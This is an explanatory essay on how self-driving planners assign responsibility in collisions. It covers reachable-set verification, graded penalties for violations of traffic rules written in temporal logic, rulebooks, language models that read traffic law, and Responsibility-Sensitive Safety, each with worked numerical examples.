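*Provably Safe Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles Through Online Verification* (Pek, 2020) explains the method in detail. An ordinary planner proposes a trajectory. The safety software takes the first part of it and adds an emergency manoeuvre, such as braking to a standstill. It then checks whether the vehicle would stay clear of every other road user's legal set throughout. If so, the vehicle may drive the first part. Otherwise it continues with the last trajectory that passed the check, and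 carries out that trajectory's emergency manoeuvre if no new trajectory passes in time.

The checked part has to be short because the reachable sets grow quickly. Without the red light or a speed limit, the car in the example could be anywhere in a stretch of about 24 m after two seconds and about 74 m after four.

Pek tested the method in 127 runs with a BMW 7 Series on a fenced track, with obstacles that included simulated cars and pedestrians. In some runs, the planner generated trajectories at random. Pek reports that the vehicle remained safe throughout. For more complicated situations, Pek used three recordings of traffic in the Munich area: a left turn, a lane change and a pedestrian crossing the road illegally. In simulations of the left turn and the pedestrian scenario, the safety software prevented collisions even when the planner ignored all other road users.

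To find out how often the software would intervene in normal traffic, Pek recorded four drives by a human driver on a 17 km route and then ran the checks on the recordings. The drive with the most interventions lasted 21 minutes, and 101 of its 6,157 checks failed, or about 1.6 per cent. Pek examined every failure and judged 47 justified and 54 unjustified.

| Reason for the failed check | Number | Pek's judgement |
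|---|---|---|
| Driver too close to the vehicle ahead | 26 | Justified |
| Very uncertain sensor data | 18 | Justified |
| Pedestrian suddenly entering the lane | 3 | Justified |
| Right-of-way rules missing from the software | 33 | Unjustified |
| Error in the optimisation software | 14 | Unjustified |
| Another vehicle leaving the mapped area | 7 | Unjustified |

This is good evidence that legal sets are small enough to drive with, though it comes from a single drive and one person's assessment. It doesn't show that the sets identify who is responsible for a collision. In the 33 right-of-way cases, the software allowed for turns by other vehicles that the priority rules would have ruled out, which led to unnecessary interventions. If one of those drivers had made the turn and hit the ego vehicle, the collision would have been inside that driver's set, so the driver would not have been responsible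 under the test.

The guarantee only covers behaviour that fits the assumptions. The same is true of *SanDRA* (2025), a newer system that uses reachable sets to check driving decisions made by a large language model. Pek argues that if a collision happens, someone else must have broken the rules. If the Munich planner only drove trajectories verified in this way, any collision still possible during the checked period would be outside the other road user's legal set. The planner would then apply its discount for rule-breaking to everyone it might hit, and the test would no longer distinguish between them.

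### When someone breaks a rule

*SPOT*, CommonRoad's prediction tool, drops an assumption about a road user as soon as it detects a violation, because a vehicle that kept assuming a speeding driver would slow down could be in serious danger. The road user's reachable set then grows, so the ego vehicle keeps further away.

This is the right response for avoiding a collision, but it undermines the responsibility test. Suppose the car in the example has run the red light and is 5 m past it. If the planner drops the red-light rule, the car may go anywhere it physically can, so its legal set includes a collision in the junction and the driver stops being responsible immediately after running the light. If the planner keeps the rule, the driver has no legal position and is responsible for any collision in the junction, even one caused by somebody else.

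The problem can arise even before a violation. In Pek's recorded example, a pedestrian walks along the pavement looking at a phone, then crosses in front of the ego vehicle. Pek had removed the ban on crossing in advance, so the set already included the pedestrian's path and the vehicle slowed down in time. If the same set were used to assign responsibility, the pedestrian would not be responsible for a collision, although the crossing was illegal under Pek's own rules.

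A planner could avoid this by computing two legal sets. It would use the larger one, computed without the broken rule, to keep its distance. To determine responsibility, it would use the other, which starts from the last moment the person was obeying the rules.

### Responsibility for mass

The planner assigns motor vehicles a small responsibility factor for their mass, whether they are inside or outside the legal set. Geisslinger and colleagues argue that there would be hardly any traffic deaths without motor vehicles, and they compare the factor to strict liability. A lorry driver well inside the legal set might have a factor of 0.1, while a cyclist in the same position has 0.

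The factor may do little to protect cyclists, because it discounts the risk to the lorry driver and not the risk that the lorry poses to others. The driver's risk is usually small already, so taking a tenth off it will rarely change which trajectory has the lowest cost. In a collision at a relative speed of 10 m/s, for example, a 15,000 kg lorry's velocity changes by about 0.9 m/s and a 1,500 kg car's by about 9.1 m/s. The factor matters more when the ego vehicle has to move closer to either a cyclist or another car, because the car's occupants may face considerable risk. Taken literally, the factor also applies to the ego vehicle, so its passengers' risk would count for slightly less.

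### Responsibility for having room to act

Geisslinger and colleagues also want the factor to reflect how much room each road user has to act. In a rear-end crash, they hold the driver behind responsible, as is usual in insurance claims. They say the planner handles this with reachable sets, but give no formula.

The inside-or-outside test alone does not produce this result. Suppose the car in the example is on a country road, 20 m behind the ego vehicle's rear bumper, and both are travelling at 10 m/s. The ego vehicle brakes at 8 m/s² and stops after 6.25 m, so its rear bumper is now 26.25 m from where the other car started. After two seconds, the other car can be up to 30 m from its starting point. A collision at 26.25 m is inside its set, so by this test the driver behind is not responsible.

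Koschi and Althoff's safe-distance rule can reverse the answer about who is responsible. It removes the space just behind the ego vehicle from the other driver's legal set, so a collision there falls outside that set. But the driver is then responsible for breaking a distance rule, whether or not there was room to act. Under this rule alone, the driver would be responsible even if the ego vehicle had just cut in and left no time to brake.

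Room to act depends on whether a driver still has a way to avoid the collision. In the example, the driver behind could stop after 6.25 m, with 20 m to spare, while the ego vehicle has already stopped and can do very little. To capture this, the planner would have to compare both drivers' options instead of checking whether one point is inside one set. Geisslinger's 2024 account of the responsibility principle keeps rule-breaking and mass but drops room to act.

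Leung, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Data-Driven Synthesis of Autonomous Vehicle Safety Concepts*, work in the opposite direction, using a judgement about responsibility to set each car's room to act. In their example, one car merges into a lane where another is already travelling fast, and they decide that the merging car should bear more of the responsibility. They therefore reduce the other car's steering and acceleration limits in the calculation, and give the merging car a lower top speed. This changes which situations count as unsafe. It is a reasonable way to express a judgement about responsibility, but the resulting sets can't be used to justify it.

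### Where the test goes wrong

An error about the traffic light is probably the most dangerous. If the ego vehicle's camera misreads another driver's green light as red, the planner cuts that driver's legal set at 20 m. It then predicts that the driver will stop and, if a collision at 25 m still seems possible, gives the driver's risk less weight, even though the driver has done nothing wrong. A gap in the map usually makes the legal set too large instead. In Pek's recordings, a vehicle turned into an unmapped parking area, where the software had no data on lanes or driving directions. Its set grew until it covered the ego vehicle's position, and almost nothing the driver did could have counted as a violation.

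The assumed physical limits can also be wrong. If the car in the example can accelerate at 8 m/s² instead of 5, it can be up to 36 m ahead after two seconds, so the collision at 35 m that the lower limit ruled out can happen. On ice, the car might only be able to brake at 2 m/s². Even if the driver braked immediately, it would slide 25 m and stop 5 m past the light. A planner that assumes a dry road would treat this as running a red light.

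*Behavior-Aware Online Prediction of Obstacle Occupancy using Zonotopes* (2025) partly addresses this problem by estimating the range of a vehicle's likely steering and acceleration from its recent movements instead of assuming fixed limits. This could help the ego vehicle detect that a car is barely slowing down. But the method uses no information about the road or its rules, so its sets describe what a driver is likely to do, whether or not it is legal.

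Some illegal behaviour is so common that a planner has to account for it. On a road with a limit of 50 km/h, a car covers about 27.8 m in two seconds at the limit and about 30.6 m at 55 km/h. A collision at 29 m is therefore outside the car's legal set if the speeding factor is 1, but inside it if the factor is 1.1. Raising the factor makes the ego vehicle more careful around speeding drivers, but it also removes their responsibility for speeding, unless the planner uses separate sets for caution and responsibility.

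A road user may also have a good reason for breaking a rule. Leung and colleagues mention a driver who briefly enters the oncoming lane because the road is blocked. A planner could allow for this if its sensors detect the obstruction. Other reasons are harder to detect. Geisslinger and colleagues acknowledge that a pedestrian who runs into the road carelessly differs from one running for their life. Yet both may leave the legal set at the same point and speed.

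Finally, the test gives a yes-or-no answer, while fault comes in degrees. In the example, the driver has no responsibility for breaking a rule if the collision is 19.9 m ahead, but is responsible if it is 20.1 m ahead. Geisslinger wants the size of the factor to depend on the severity of the violation, but the set only shows whether a position is legal. It also can't detect violations that don't affect position, such as changing lanes without indicating.

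The test can also fail to find anyone responsible when somebody has made a mistake. Suppose the ego vehicle is in the left lane of a motorway, another car is in the right lane, and both move into the empty middle lane at the same time. Each may legally change lanes, so the place where they collide can be inside both legal sets. The mistake was to move without checking whether the other car was doing the same, and a set calculated for each car separately does not contain that information.

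## Turning traffic law into graded penalties

Researchers can grade how serious a violation is by writing each traffic rule as a formula in temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic. A program can then calculate the margin by which a trajectory satisfies or violates the rule.

### From statute to formula

Section 4(1) of the German Road Traffic Regulation requires drivers to stay far enough behind the vehicle ahead to be able to stop if it brakes suddenly. Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues (2020), in *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, turned this and other motorway rules into formulas in four steps:

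1. They collected the relevant statutes and court decisions, and consulted lawyers.
2. They restated each rule in precise everyday language that lawyers could check. Their version of the distance rule also covers cut-ins: if another vehicle cuts in, the driver behind has a fixed time to restore the distance.
3. They defined predicates, which are statements a computer can check against measurements. Two vehicles are in the same lane, for example, if there is a lane that both of them overlap.
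4. They combined the predicates into a formula.

With ∧ for "and" and ⇒ for "implies", the distance rule is

always [ (other vehicle in the same lane ∧ other vehicle ahead ∧ no cut-in began in the last 3 s) ⇒ gap > d_safe ].

The safe distance depends on the speeds of the following vehicle (v_f) and the leading one (v_l), how hard each can brake (a_f and a_l), and the follower's reaction time t_d:

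d_safe = v_f² / (2a_f) − v_l² / (2a_l) + v_f t_d.

Maierhofer and colleagues assume braking of 10 m/s² for the follower and 10.5 m/s² for the leader, and a reaction time of 0.3 s, none of which are in the statute. If both vehicles are travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h), the safe distance is 45 − 42.9 + 9 = 11.1 m. A reaction time of 0.3 s suits a computer. With 1 s, which is more realistic for a person, the distance would be 32.1 m.

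The cut-in clause affects responsibility because, unlike the safe-distance rule for reachable sets, it gives the driver behind 3 s to drop back after the ego vehicle cuts in. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (Halder, Kiltz and colleagues, 2026) uses the same clause but allows only 2 s. Both versions excuse the driver behind, but assigning blame to the driver who cut in would require a separate rule about merging.

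### How often drivers break the formalised rules

Maierhofer and colleagues checked eight rules against recordings, each several seconds long, of more than 2,500 vehicles on German motorways. About 63 per cent of the vehicles kept the safe distance and 78 per cent kept to the speed limit. Only 37 per cent obeyed all eight, and the other 63 per cent broke at least one. The violation rates for the separate rules add up to only 65 per cent, so few vehicles can have broken more than one.

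The distance result is striking because a human driver has to do so little to satisfy the formula. But because the formula uses "always", a single moment too close counts as a violation.

*Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff, 2022) expresses traffic rules for junctions in temporal logic. Its stop-sign rule requires a vehicle to stand still for 3 s within a metre of the line. About 90 per cent of the vehicles at two recorded junctions complied, but most of them never passed a stop sign and so could not break the rule. Compliance must have been much lower among drivers who did face one. Many rolled slowly through, and some stopped on the line or just beyond it.

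A planner that discounted a person's risk for any violation of these rules would therefore discount the risk of most motorway drivers. It could not do so for cyclists or pedestrians at junctions, because the junction rules do not cover them.

### Robustness as a measure of severity

Robustness is the signed margin by which a trajectory satisfies a formula, positive if the trajectory keeps the rule and negative if it breaks it. For the distance rule, the margin at each moment is the gap minus the safe distance. "Always" takes the smallest margin over time and "eventually" the largest. "And" takes the smaller of two margins, "or" takes the larger, and "not" reverses the sign.

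Suppose the ego vehicle is following a car travelling at a constant 30 m/s, and a candidate trajectory briefly speeds up to 31 m/s.

| Time | Ego speed | Gap | Safe distance | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 30 m/s | 14.0 m | 11.1 m | 2.9 m |
| 1 s | 31 m/s | 13.5 m | 14.5 m | −1.0 m |
| 2 s | 30 m/s | 13.0 m | 11.1 m | 1.9 m |

The robustness is −1.0 m, the smallest of the three margins. The gap is shorter at 2 s, but the violation happens at 1 s because the extra metre per second adds 3.3 m to the safe distance. Halder and colleagues turn robustness η into a cost with

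c = −min(0, η),

so this trajectory costs 1.0 and one that keeps the rule costs nothing. *Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) prefers robustness to a yes-or-no check because the latter makes no allowance for reasonable deviations, such as briefly exceeding the speed limit to avoid an obstacle.

The smallest margin records only the worst moment, so a car that leaves its lane by half a metre for one second has the same robustness as one that does so for three seconds. Halder and colleagues therefore add a term for duration. With the settings in their tests, each further 0.2 s outside the lane counts about as much as another metre. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) suggests measuring speeding as the time above the limit multiplied by the greatest excess. This measure treats ten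 seconds at 5 km/h over the limit as equal to one second at 50 km/h over it, though few people would consider them equally blameworthy.

Different rules also have margins in different units, such as metres, seconds and metres per second. Halder and colleagues set a scale for each rule by hand and leave automatic scaling to future work. Even with automatic scaling, a designer would have to choose a function that turns the cost into a responsibility factor. With r = 0.8 × min(1, c / 5 m), for example, the 1 m shortfall in the table would give a factor of 0.16. The designer would have to choose the 0.8 and the 5 m, because they don't come from the law or the cost formula.

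### Weighted sums and rulebooks

If the planner puts these costs into a weighted sum, many small gains in comfort can outweigh a violation. Suppose a car can take a series of bends more smoothly by cutting across a solid line. In this invented example, discomfort has a weight of 1.

| | Stay in lane | Cross the line |
|---|---|---|
| Greatest distance over the line | 0 | 0.5 m |
| Discomfort at each time step | 0.6 | 0.3 |
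| Total for 20 steps, line weight 10 | 12 | **11** |
| Total for 20 steps, line weight 20 | **12** | 16 |
| Total for 60 steps, line weight 20 | 36 | **28** |

Doubling the penalty weight for crossing the line stops the car from crossing it, but when the planner looks further ahead, it adds up more small gains from crossing, and these can outweigh the penalty again.

Censi and colleagues avoid this with a rulebook, a set of rules in order of priority. One outcome is at least as good as another if, for every rule it violates more, there is a higher-ranking rule that it violates less. If the rule against crossing the line ranks above comfort, the car stays in its lane however many bends there are. A rulebook can also leave two rules unranked, so that manufacturers can decide between them. They developed the method at the self-driving company nuTonomy, where the production software had about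 15 rules. They estimated that covering all the traffic rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200.

Strict ranking has the opposite weakness, because a trivial difference in a high-ranking rule overrides everything below it. Halder and colleagues give the example of two trajectories with costs of 3.005 and 3.006 on the higher rule, and 100 and 2 on the lower one. The first trajectory ranks higher because its cost on the higher rule is 0.001 less, although its cost on the lower rule is fifty times greater. They fix this by sorting violations into intervals and treating those in the same interval as equal. Exceeding the speed limit by 0.5 or 1 km/h might then count the same, while exceeding it by 10 km/h would count as much worse.

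They illustrate this with a broken-down vehicle that blocks the lane. Avoiding a collision ranks first, progress second and staying in the lane third.

| Trajectory | Collision | Lost progress | Lane violation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes and returns to the lane | 0 | 1 | 1 | **5** |
| Passes but does not return | 0 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Passes, gets furthest, does not return | 0 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
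| Stays in the lane | 0 | 5 | 0 | 20 |
| Collides | 1 | 4 | 0 | 48 |

The total is the weighted sum 32 × collision + 4 × lost progress + lane violation. It reproduces the strict ranking because each cost has a maximum, so the lower-ranking costs can never add up to one step of a higher one. *ScenicRules* (2026), a benchmark for self-driving systems, describes a simpler score based on the same idea. Each broken rule adds a penalty that is a power of two set by the rule's rank, so breaking a rule worth 8 is worse than breaking those worth 4, 2 and 1 together. The score doesn't depend on how badly a trajectory breaks each rule.

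The result still depends on how the rules are ranked. If staying in the lane ranked above progress, the weights would be 32, 8 and 1. The penalty would then be 5 for staying behind the broken-down vehicle and 9 for passing it, so the car would wait. Halder and colleagues use roughly this order in their larger tests, where lane-keeping ranks sixth of twelve rules and keeping to the schedule ranks last.

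Those tests covered 1,750 CommonRoad scenarios. Optimising the rules one after another, the usual method for strict rankings, failed to find a solution in 51.3 per cent of them and took 4.9 s on average. The single sum took 0.38 s, which is much faster but still longer than the 0.2 s between the planner's trajectory updates. The tests compared costs and computing times and didn't measure whether the ranking prevents crashes.

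### Fault as a rank

Censi and colleagues also used a rulebook to rank collisions by fault. In their experiment, a car was travelling at 9.5 m/s when its planner received false information that two vehicles had appeared about 12 m ahead, both moving slowly towards it. One was driving the wrong way in the car's lane, and the other was in the opposite lane. Braking was limited to 3.5 m/s², so the car could not avoid a collision.

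When all collisions counted equally, the planner swerved into the opposite lane, because the longer path gave the car more room to slow down. When collisions that were the car's own fault ranked as worse than those caused by others, the car stayed in its lane and hit the wrong-way vehicle at a higher speed.

This ranking is a much stronger responsibility term than the Munich planner's. Suppose a planner must choose between an at-fault collision at 1 m/s and a collision at 9 m/s that is someone else's fault. A responsibility factor of 0.5 applied to the speed would reduce the 9 to 4.5, and the planner would still choose the 1 m/s collision. Under the ranking, it would choose the 9 m/s collision, because the severity of collisions that are someone else's fault only matters when the at-fault costs are equal.

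In a full rulebook, Censi and colleagues would put human safety first. Fault would then matter only in choosing between outcomes that are equally safe for people, and such ties would be rare unless the designer grouped similar levels of harm into intervals. They argue that national or global regulations, not engineers, should set the priorities for safety and liability after public debate.

### Safe gaps and appropriate speeds

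Maierhofer and colleagues explain that many traffic rules are deliberately vague so that courts can decide cases with little evidence. They replace the vague terms with thresholds because a self-driving vehicle records its surroundings and can apply precise rules. In their motorway rules, braking is "abrupt" beyond 2 m/s², and a car with a clear road ahead impedes traffic if it is driving at least 54 km/h slower than it could.

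An appropriate speed becomes one at which the driver could stop within the distance they can see. Counting only the braking distance, a driver who can see 80 m ahead could travel at up to 40 m/s if the car brakes at 10 m/s². If a wet road halves the deceleration, the limit falls to about 28 m/s. To judge whether another driver is going too fast, the ego vehicle would have to estimate how far that driver can see and how much grip their car has, as well as their speed.

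*Mind the Gaps* (2025) looks at the same problem in the British Highway Code. Under Rule 171, drivers should wait for a "safe gap" before they move off at a junction, a phrase that people can interpret but software may not be able to. The code's wording also provides a rough grading. Breaking a rule that uses "MUST" or "MUST NOT" is an offence, while most other rules describe what a good driver does. A planner could give the legally binding rules a larger responsibility factor, although failing to wait for a safe gap may be more dangerous than many offences.

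### Crossing a solid line to pass a cyclist

Some violations seem justified. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020) proposes writing such exceptions into the rule's conditions. The Highway Code does this for solid lines, which drivers may cross to overtake a cyclist travelling at 10 mph or less if the road is clear. A rulebook can instead rank collisions as worse than line-crossing, so that a car may cross the line to avoid an unexpected obstacle. That ranking doesn't permit overtaking a slow cyclist, because the car can avoid a collision by staying behind.

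Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025) simulated this case at Delft University of Technology in *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons*. A car comes up behind a cyclist riding at 5 km/h on a road with no oncoming traffic, where double solid lines forbid overtaking. The researchers compared four trajectories: overtaking with a small, medium or large gap, and staying behind.

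Every trajectory received a score between 0 and 1 from each of three points of view. The policymaker wants the car to stay on its side of the road, the driver doesn't want to be stuck behind the cyclist, and the cyclist wants enough room and no car close behind for long. With equal weights, overtaking with the smallest gap had the highest total and staying behind had the lowest. Giving the cyclist more weight favoured overtaking with the largest gap, and giving the policymaker more weight favoured staying behind. For some weightings, a small change altered which trajectory scored highest.

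Much of this result comes from the scoring functions. For a car one metre over the line, the policymaker's score at that moment is still 0.82, and at three metres it is 0.55. Suryana and colleagues acknowledge that a police officer might see compliance as all or nothing, which would make both scores 0. Waiting close behind the cyclist, however, lowers two of the three scores.

The functions also reward a trajectory that was not among the four. They penalize time behind the cyclist only when the car is within a certain distance, so a car that dropped back beyond that distance and followed at 5 km/h would get a perfect score from all three functions, including the one for the driver who wants to save time.

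Suryana and colleagues multiply the total by a "balance function", which falls to zero if anyone is given no weight. The function depends only on the weights, so it multiplies all four scores by the same number and, unless that number is zero, cannot change which trajectory scores highest. They say their method is meant to reveal conflicts between people's reasons and does not endorse breaking the law. It reveals these conflicts well, but the scores depend too much on the chosen curves to show that crossing the line is justified.

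### Language models that read traffic law

Writing formulas by hand is slow, and experts have to revise them when the law changes. *TR2MTL* (2024) uses a large language model to translate traffic rules into temporal logic. *LLM-Based Semantic Modeling and Cooperative Evolutionary Fuzzing for Traffic Violation Scenario Generation* (2026) uses one to find the conditions under which a vehicle would break a rule, and builds test scenarios from them. For a rule against entering a crosswalk while a pedestrian is crossing, the model separates the condition (a pedestrian is crossing) from the forbidden action (entering the crosswalk). *Large Language Models and Their Applications in Roadway Safety and Mobility Enhancement* (2025) describes a driving system that looks up the laws, manuals and court precedents relevant to the vehicle's current situation.

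Finding the right provision is hard. Jian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving*, note that a search for the rules on roadworks may return general speed limits instead. They divided Chinese traffic law into 310 provisions and asked a language model which of 227 categories, such as types of junction or weather, each provision applied to. Without help, the model found about 96 per cent of the correct categories, but only 19 per cent of the categories it assigned were correct. For example, it often assigned provisions to junctions or crosswalks when they only mentioned traffic lights.

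Jian and colleagues then trained a short prompt for each category. This raised the share of right answers to 76 per cent, and the method still found 95 per cent of the correct categories. It scored 0.804 on a measure that combines the two, compared with 0.513 for the best alternative. They used a small model with eight billion parameters, so the strongest current models may well do better.

They also had the model write driving requirements for 5,897 recorded scenarios and compared these with requirements that people had derived from the law. Accuracy rose by 36.9 per cent for mandatory behaviour and 38.2 per cent for prohibited behaviour. However, the measures give higher scores to similar wording and meaning, so a requirement that wrongly says "must" instead of "must not" could still score well because nearly all the words match. In field tests, they ran the system in a vehicle, where it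 monitored compliance in real time.

The requirements state what a vehicle must or must not do, but not how serious a violation would be. A language model could estimate that from the schedules of fines and penalty points, where lawmakers have already graded many violations. These grades have a public source, unlike a weight chosen by an engineer, but lawmakers set them to punish and deter drivers, not to decide how much protection a driver should lose.

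## Responsibility-Sensitive Safety: duties stated as distances and responses

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) starts from the legal duty to take reasonable care, which is less definite than a written traffic rule. It turns this duty into distances that road users must keep and responses they must make when a distance becomes too short. Anyone who fails to respond properly is responsible for a resulting collision. RSS has no degrees of responsibility, unlike graded penalties, which measure how far a driver has departed from a written rule.

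Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) developed RSS at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, they argue that test driving alone can't show that a self-driving car is safe enough. Human driving leads to about one death per million hours, and they think the public will expect machines to be a thousand times safer. Confirming that would take about 30 billion miles of driving, and the test would have to be repeated after every change to the planning software.

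Responsibility-Sensitive Safety aims for a car that never causes an accident and can make up for other people's reasonable mistakes. It does not aim for a car that is never in an accident, because no car could guarantee that. A car with others on all sides can do nothing if one of them steers into it.

### Five rules and a proper response

RSS formalises five rules:

1. Never run into the back of another vehicle.
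2. Leave other drivers enough room when moving in front of them.
3. Right of way is given, not taken.
4. Drive cautiously wherever something could be hidden from view.
5. Prevent any accident you can, unless doing so would cause a different one.

Under the third rule, priority does not excuse a driver who could have stopped. For example, a driver approaching a junction on a green light must brake for a car stuck in it if there is enough room to stop.

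The model uses two gaps between cars, one along the road and one across it. A situation is dangerous when both gaps are shorter than their safe minimums. Two cars side by side in separate lanes have no gap along the road, but they are safe as long as the sideways gap is wide enough. The proper response depends on which gap became unsafe last. Each driver has a fixed reaction time before having to brake.

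| Last gap to become unsafe | Proper response |
|---|---|
| Along the road, same direction | The car behind brakes. The car in front may also brake, up to a set limit. |
| Along the road, opposite directions | Both cars brake, and the one going the wrong way brakes harder. |
| Sideways | Any car moving towards the other stops moving sideways. |
| At a junction | The car without priority usually has to brake. |

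This order matters when a car cuts in. Suppose the ego vehicle and a car in the next lane are both travelling at 20 m/s, with the other car 10 m ahead. A 10 m gap is too short for following, but it does no harm while the cars are in separate lanes. If the other car moves across, the sideways gap becomes unsafe last, so the other driver must stop moving over and is responsible if they don't. The safe-distance rule for reachable sets would make the ego vehicle responsible. RSS also covers two cars that move into the same empty lane from opposite sides. Both must stop moving sideways, and if neither does, both are responsible.

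### Deriving the following distance

The safe following distance is based on a pessimistic scenario in which the car in front brakes as hard as anyone could reasonably expect, while the driver behind accelerates throughout the reaction time and then brakes only moderately.

1. During the reaction time ρ, the rear car travels v_r ρ + ½ a_accel ρ². Its speed rises from v_r to v_r + a_accel ρ.
2. It then brakes at a_min, the least braking that counts as a proper response, and travels another (v_r + a_accel ρ)² / (2a_min) before it stops.
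3. The front car brakes at a_max, the most that the driver behind has to allow for, and stops after v_f² / (2a_max).
4. The gap has to cover the difference:

d_min = v_r ρ + ½ a_accel ρ² + (v_r + a_accel ρ)² / (2a_min) − v_f² / (2a_max).

If the result is negative, the minimum is zero. For two cars at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with a reaction time of 1 s, acceleration of 2 m/s², own braking of 4 m/s² and front braking of 8 m/s², the distance is

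20 + 1 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 m.

Changing one assumption at a time gives very different distances:

| Assumption | Safe distance |
|---|---|
| As above | 56.5 m |
| Front car brakes at no more than 6 m/s² | 48.2 m |
| Rear car does not accelerate while its driver reacts | 45.0 m |
| Reaction time of 0.5 s | 40.4 m |
| Rear car brakes at 6 m/s² or more | 36.3 m |

These choices can decide who is responsible. Suppose a car has been following another at 50 m for some time, both at 20 m/s, when the front car brakes at 8 m/s² for an obstacle. The driver behind accelerates at 2 m/s² for a second and then brakes at 4 m/s². The front car stops after 25 m, which leaves the rear car 75 m to stop. It needs 81.5 m, so they collide.

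If the limit on front braking is 8 m/s², the safe distance is 56.5 m, and the driver behind is responsible for not having dropped back. If the limit is 6 m/s², the safe distance is 48.2 m, so the driver behind acted properly and the driver in front is responsible for braking too hard.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set these values, with different ones for human drivers and self-driving cars, and for dry and icy roads. A higher limit on how hard the car in front is assumed to brake covers more of what drivers do, but it makes the self-driving car keep a longer distance. With an infinite limit, the self-driving car would have to treat every moving car ahead as if it were stationary.

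*Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) describes the values as a culturally sensitive balance between safety and usefulness. The values vary widely. The German distance rule discussed earlier has nearly the same formula, but with the values Maierhofer and colleagues chose, it requires about 7 m at 20 m/s. A driver following at 30 m at that speed would easily comply with that rule but be far too close under the example values for RSS.

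### If everyone complies

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that if all road users respond properly, there will be no collisions. When one car follows another, the gap between them must become unsafe before they can collide. At the moment it first becomes unsafe, the gap is still just long enough for the rear car to react late, brake moderately and stop in time. A driver who responds properly therefore either restores a safe gap or stops without hitting anything. The same reasoning applies each time the gap becomes unsafe.

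*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) proved this part of the model, for movement along the road, with the theorem prover KeYmaera X. The researchers also turned the formal model into Python code to compare it with simulated cars and look for counterexamples.

A single car can secure part of the guarantee on its own. If it responds properly, it will not run into the back of another car, provided the car in front doesn't reverse or brake harder than the limit. Whether other road users run into it depends on their behavior. *Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement* (2024) points out that the proof requires every road user in the scenario, not only the ego vehicle, to meet certain constraints.

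When a car's view is blocked, RSS lets it assume that hidden road users are moving at a reasonable speed and responding properly to others. If the car had to allow for a vehicle coming around every corner at any speed, it would never pull out of a side road.

The ego vehicle is entitled to assume that the car ahead will brake for anything in its way, but sometimes that assumption is wrong. Suppose the ego vehicle is following another car at a safe distance when that car swerves at the last moment around a stationary vehicle, and the ego vehicle hits the stationary vehicle. The driver who swerved did not respond properly, but wasn't in the collision. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues concede that nobody is clearly responsible.

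### Drivers who have never heard of it

George and colleagues object that in mixed traffic some people may not know the proper response or be able to carry it out. Suppose a driver keeps exactly 56.5 m from the car in front but needs 2 s to react instead of 1. If the car in front brakes to a stop at 8 m/s², the driver hits it at about 8 m/s, even without accelerating before braking. Under RSS this driver is responsible, whether the delay came from a phone or old age. A regulator could assume a reaction time of 2 s for human drivers, but the safe distance would grow to 91 m, which very few drivers would keep.

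The problem is worse for pedestrians. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give the example of someone running along a residential street at 10 km/h. Cars should not enter the runner's path less than 15 m ahead. If a car enters farther ahead than that and the runner doesn't stop, the runner is responsible for the collision. The 15 m looks like a mistake, because the stated reaction time of 0.5 s and acceleration and braking of 2 m/s² give only about 5 m. A car that enters 10 m ahead is at fault under the 15 m limit but not under the 5 m one, and the runner is unlikely to know about either limit.

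Self-driving vehicles can also fail to respond. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) notes that if the perception software misses a car ahead, the ego vehicle is not guaranteed to follow the first rule. The proof that a planner follows RSS assumes that the planner has an accurate picture of the road.

### Constraint, filter or cost

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use RSS as a constraint on driving commands. RSS calculates a limit on the ego vehicle's acceleration for each nearby road user, and the vehicle obeys the strictest limit. The planner can optimise comfort and progress within these limits. Because the calculation treats road users one at a time, it stays manageable in heavy traffic.

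In the 50 m example, where the safe distance is 56.5 m, the constraint would rule out every trajectory that doesn't brake at 4 m/s² or more after the reaction time. The braking would last only about a quarter of a second, because slowing from 20 to 19 m/s shortens the safe distance by more than 6 m, which makes the gap safe again.

A filter passes the planner's commands through unchanged until a gap is about to become unsafe, then replaces them with the proper response. *Safe Arrival Scheduling at Constraint Waypoints in UAM Corridors* (2026) assumes such a filter for aircraft flying one behind another over cities, and uses the RSS distance to calculate how far apart to schedule their arrivals. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) uses RSS to assess driving software that runs outside the vehicle. It applies the rules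 only from the ego vehicle's side because the software doesn't control the other cars.

If the RSS distance were a cost term, comfort or progress could outweigh the penalty for the missing 6.5 m in the example, and the proof would no longer hold. For testing, a graded measure is more useful. *ScenePilot* (2026), which generates dangerous traffic scenarios, combines RSS margins with time to collision in a single safety score. RSS distances alone are too conservative for that purpose because they class many situations as dangerous long before a crash is likely.

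The same caution reduces the number of cars a lane can carry. If every car is 4.5 m long and follows at exactly 56.5 m, a lane at 20 m/s carries about 1,180 cars an hour. If each car can be relied on to brake at 6 m/s² instead of 4, the lane carries about 1,760. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues themselves consider a gap of 1.5 s too defensive for ordinary motorway driving, and 56.5 m at 20 m/s is a gap of 2.8 s. Under RSS, cars could follow more closely only if they reacted faster or could be relied on to brake harder.

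Researchers who have compared RSS with other methods also find it cautious:

- *An Efficient Safety-oriented Car-following Model for Connected Automated Vehicles Considering Discrete Signals* (2023) tested a model in which cars tell each other when they brake. With a communication delay of 0.1 s, the model allowed a gap of 0.45 s at 120 km/h. It needed shorter gaps than RSS, especially above 30 km/h. The comparison used pairs in which the car behind could brake harder than the one in front, where RSS is at its most wasteful.
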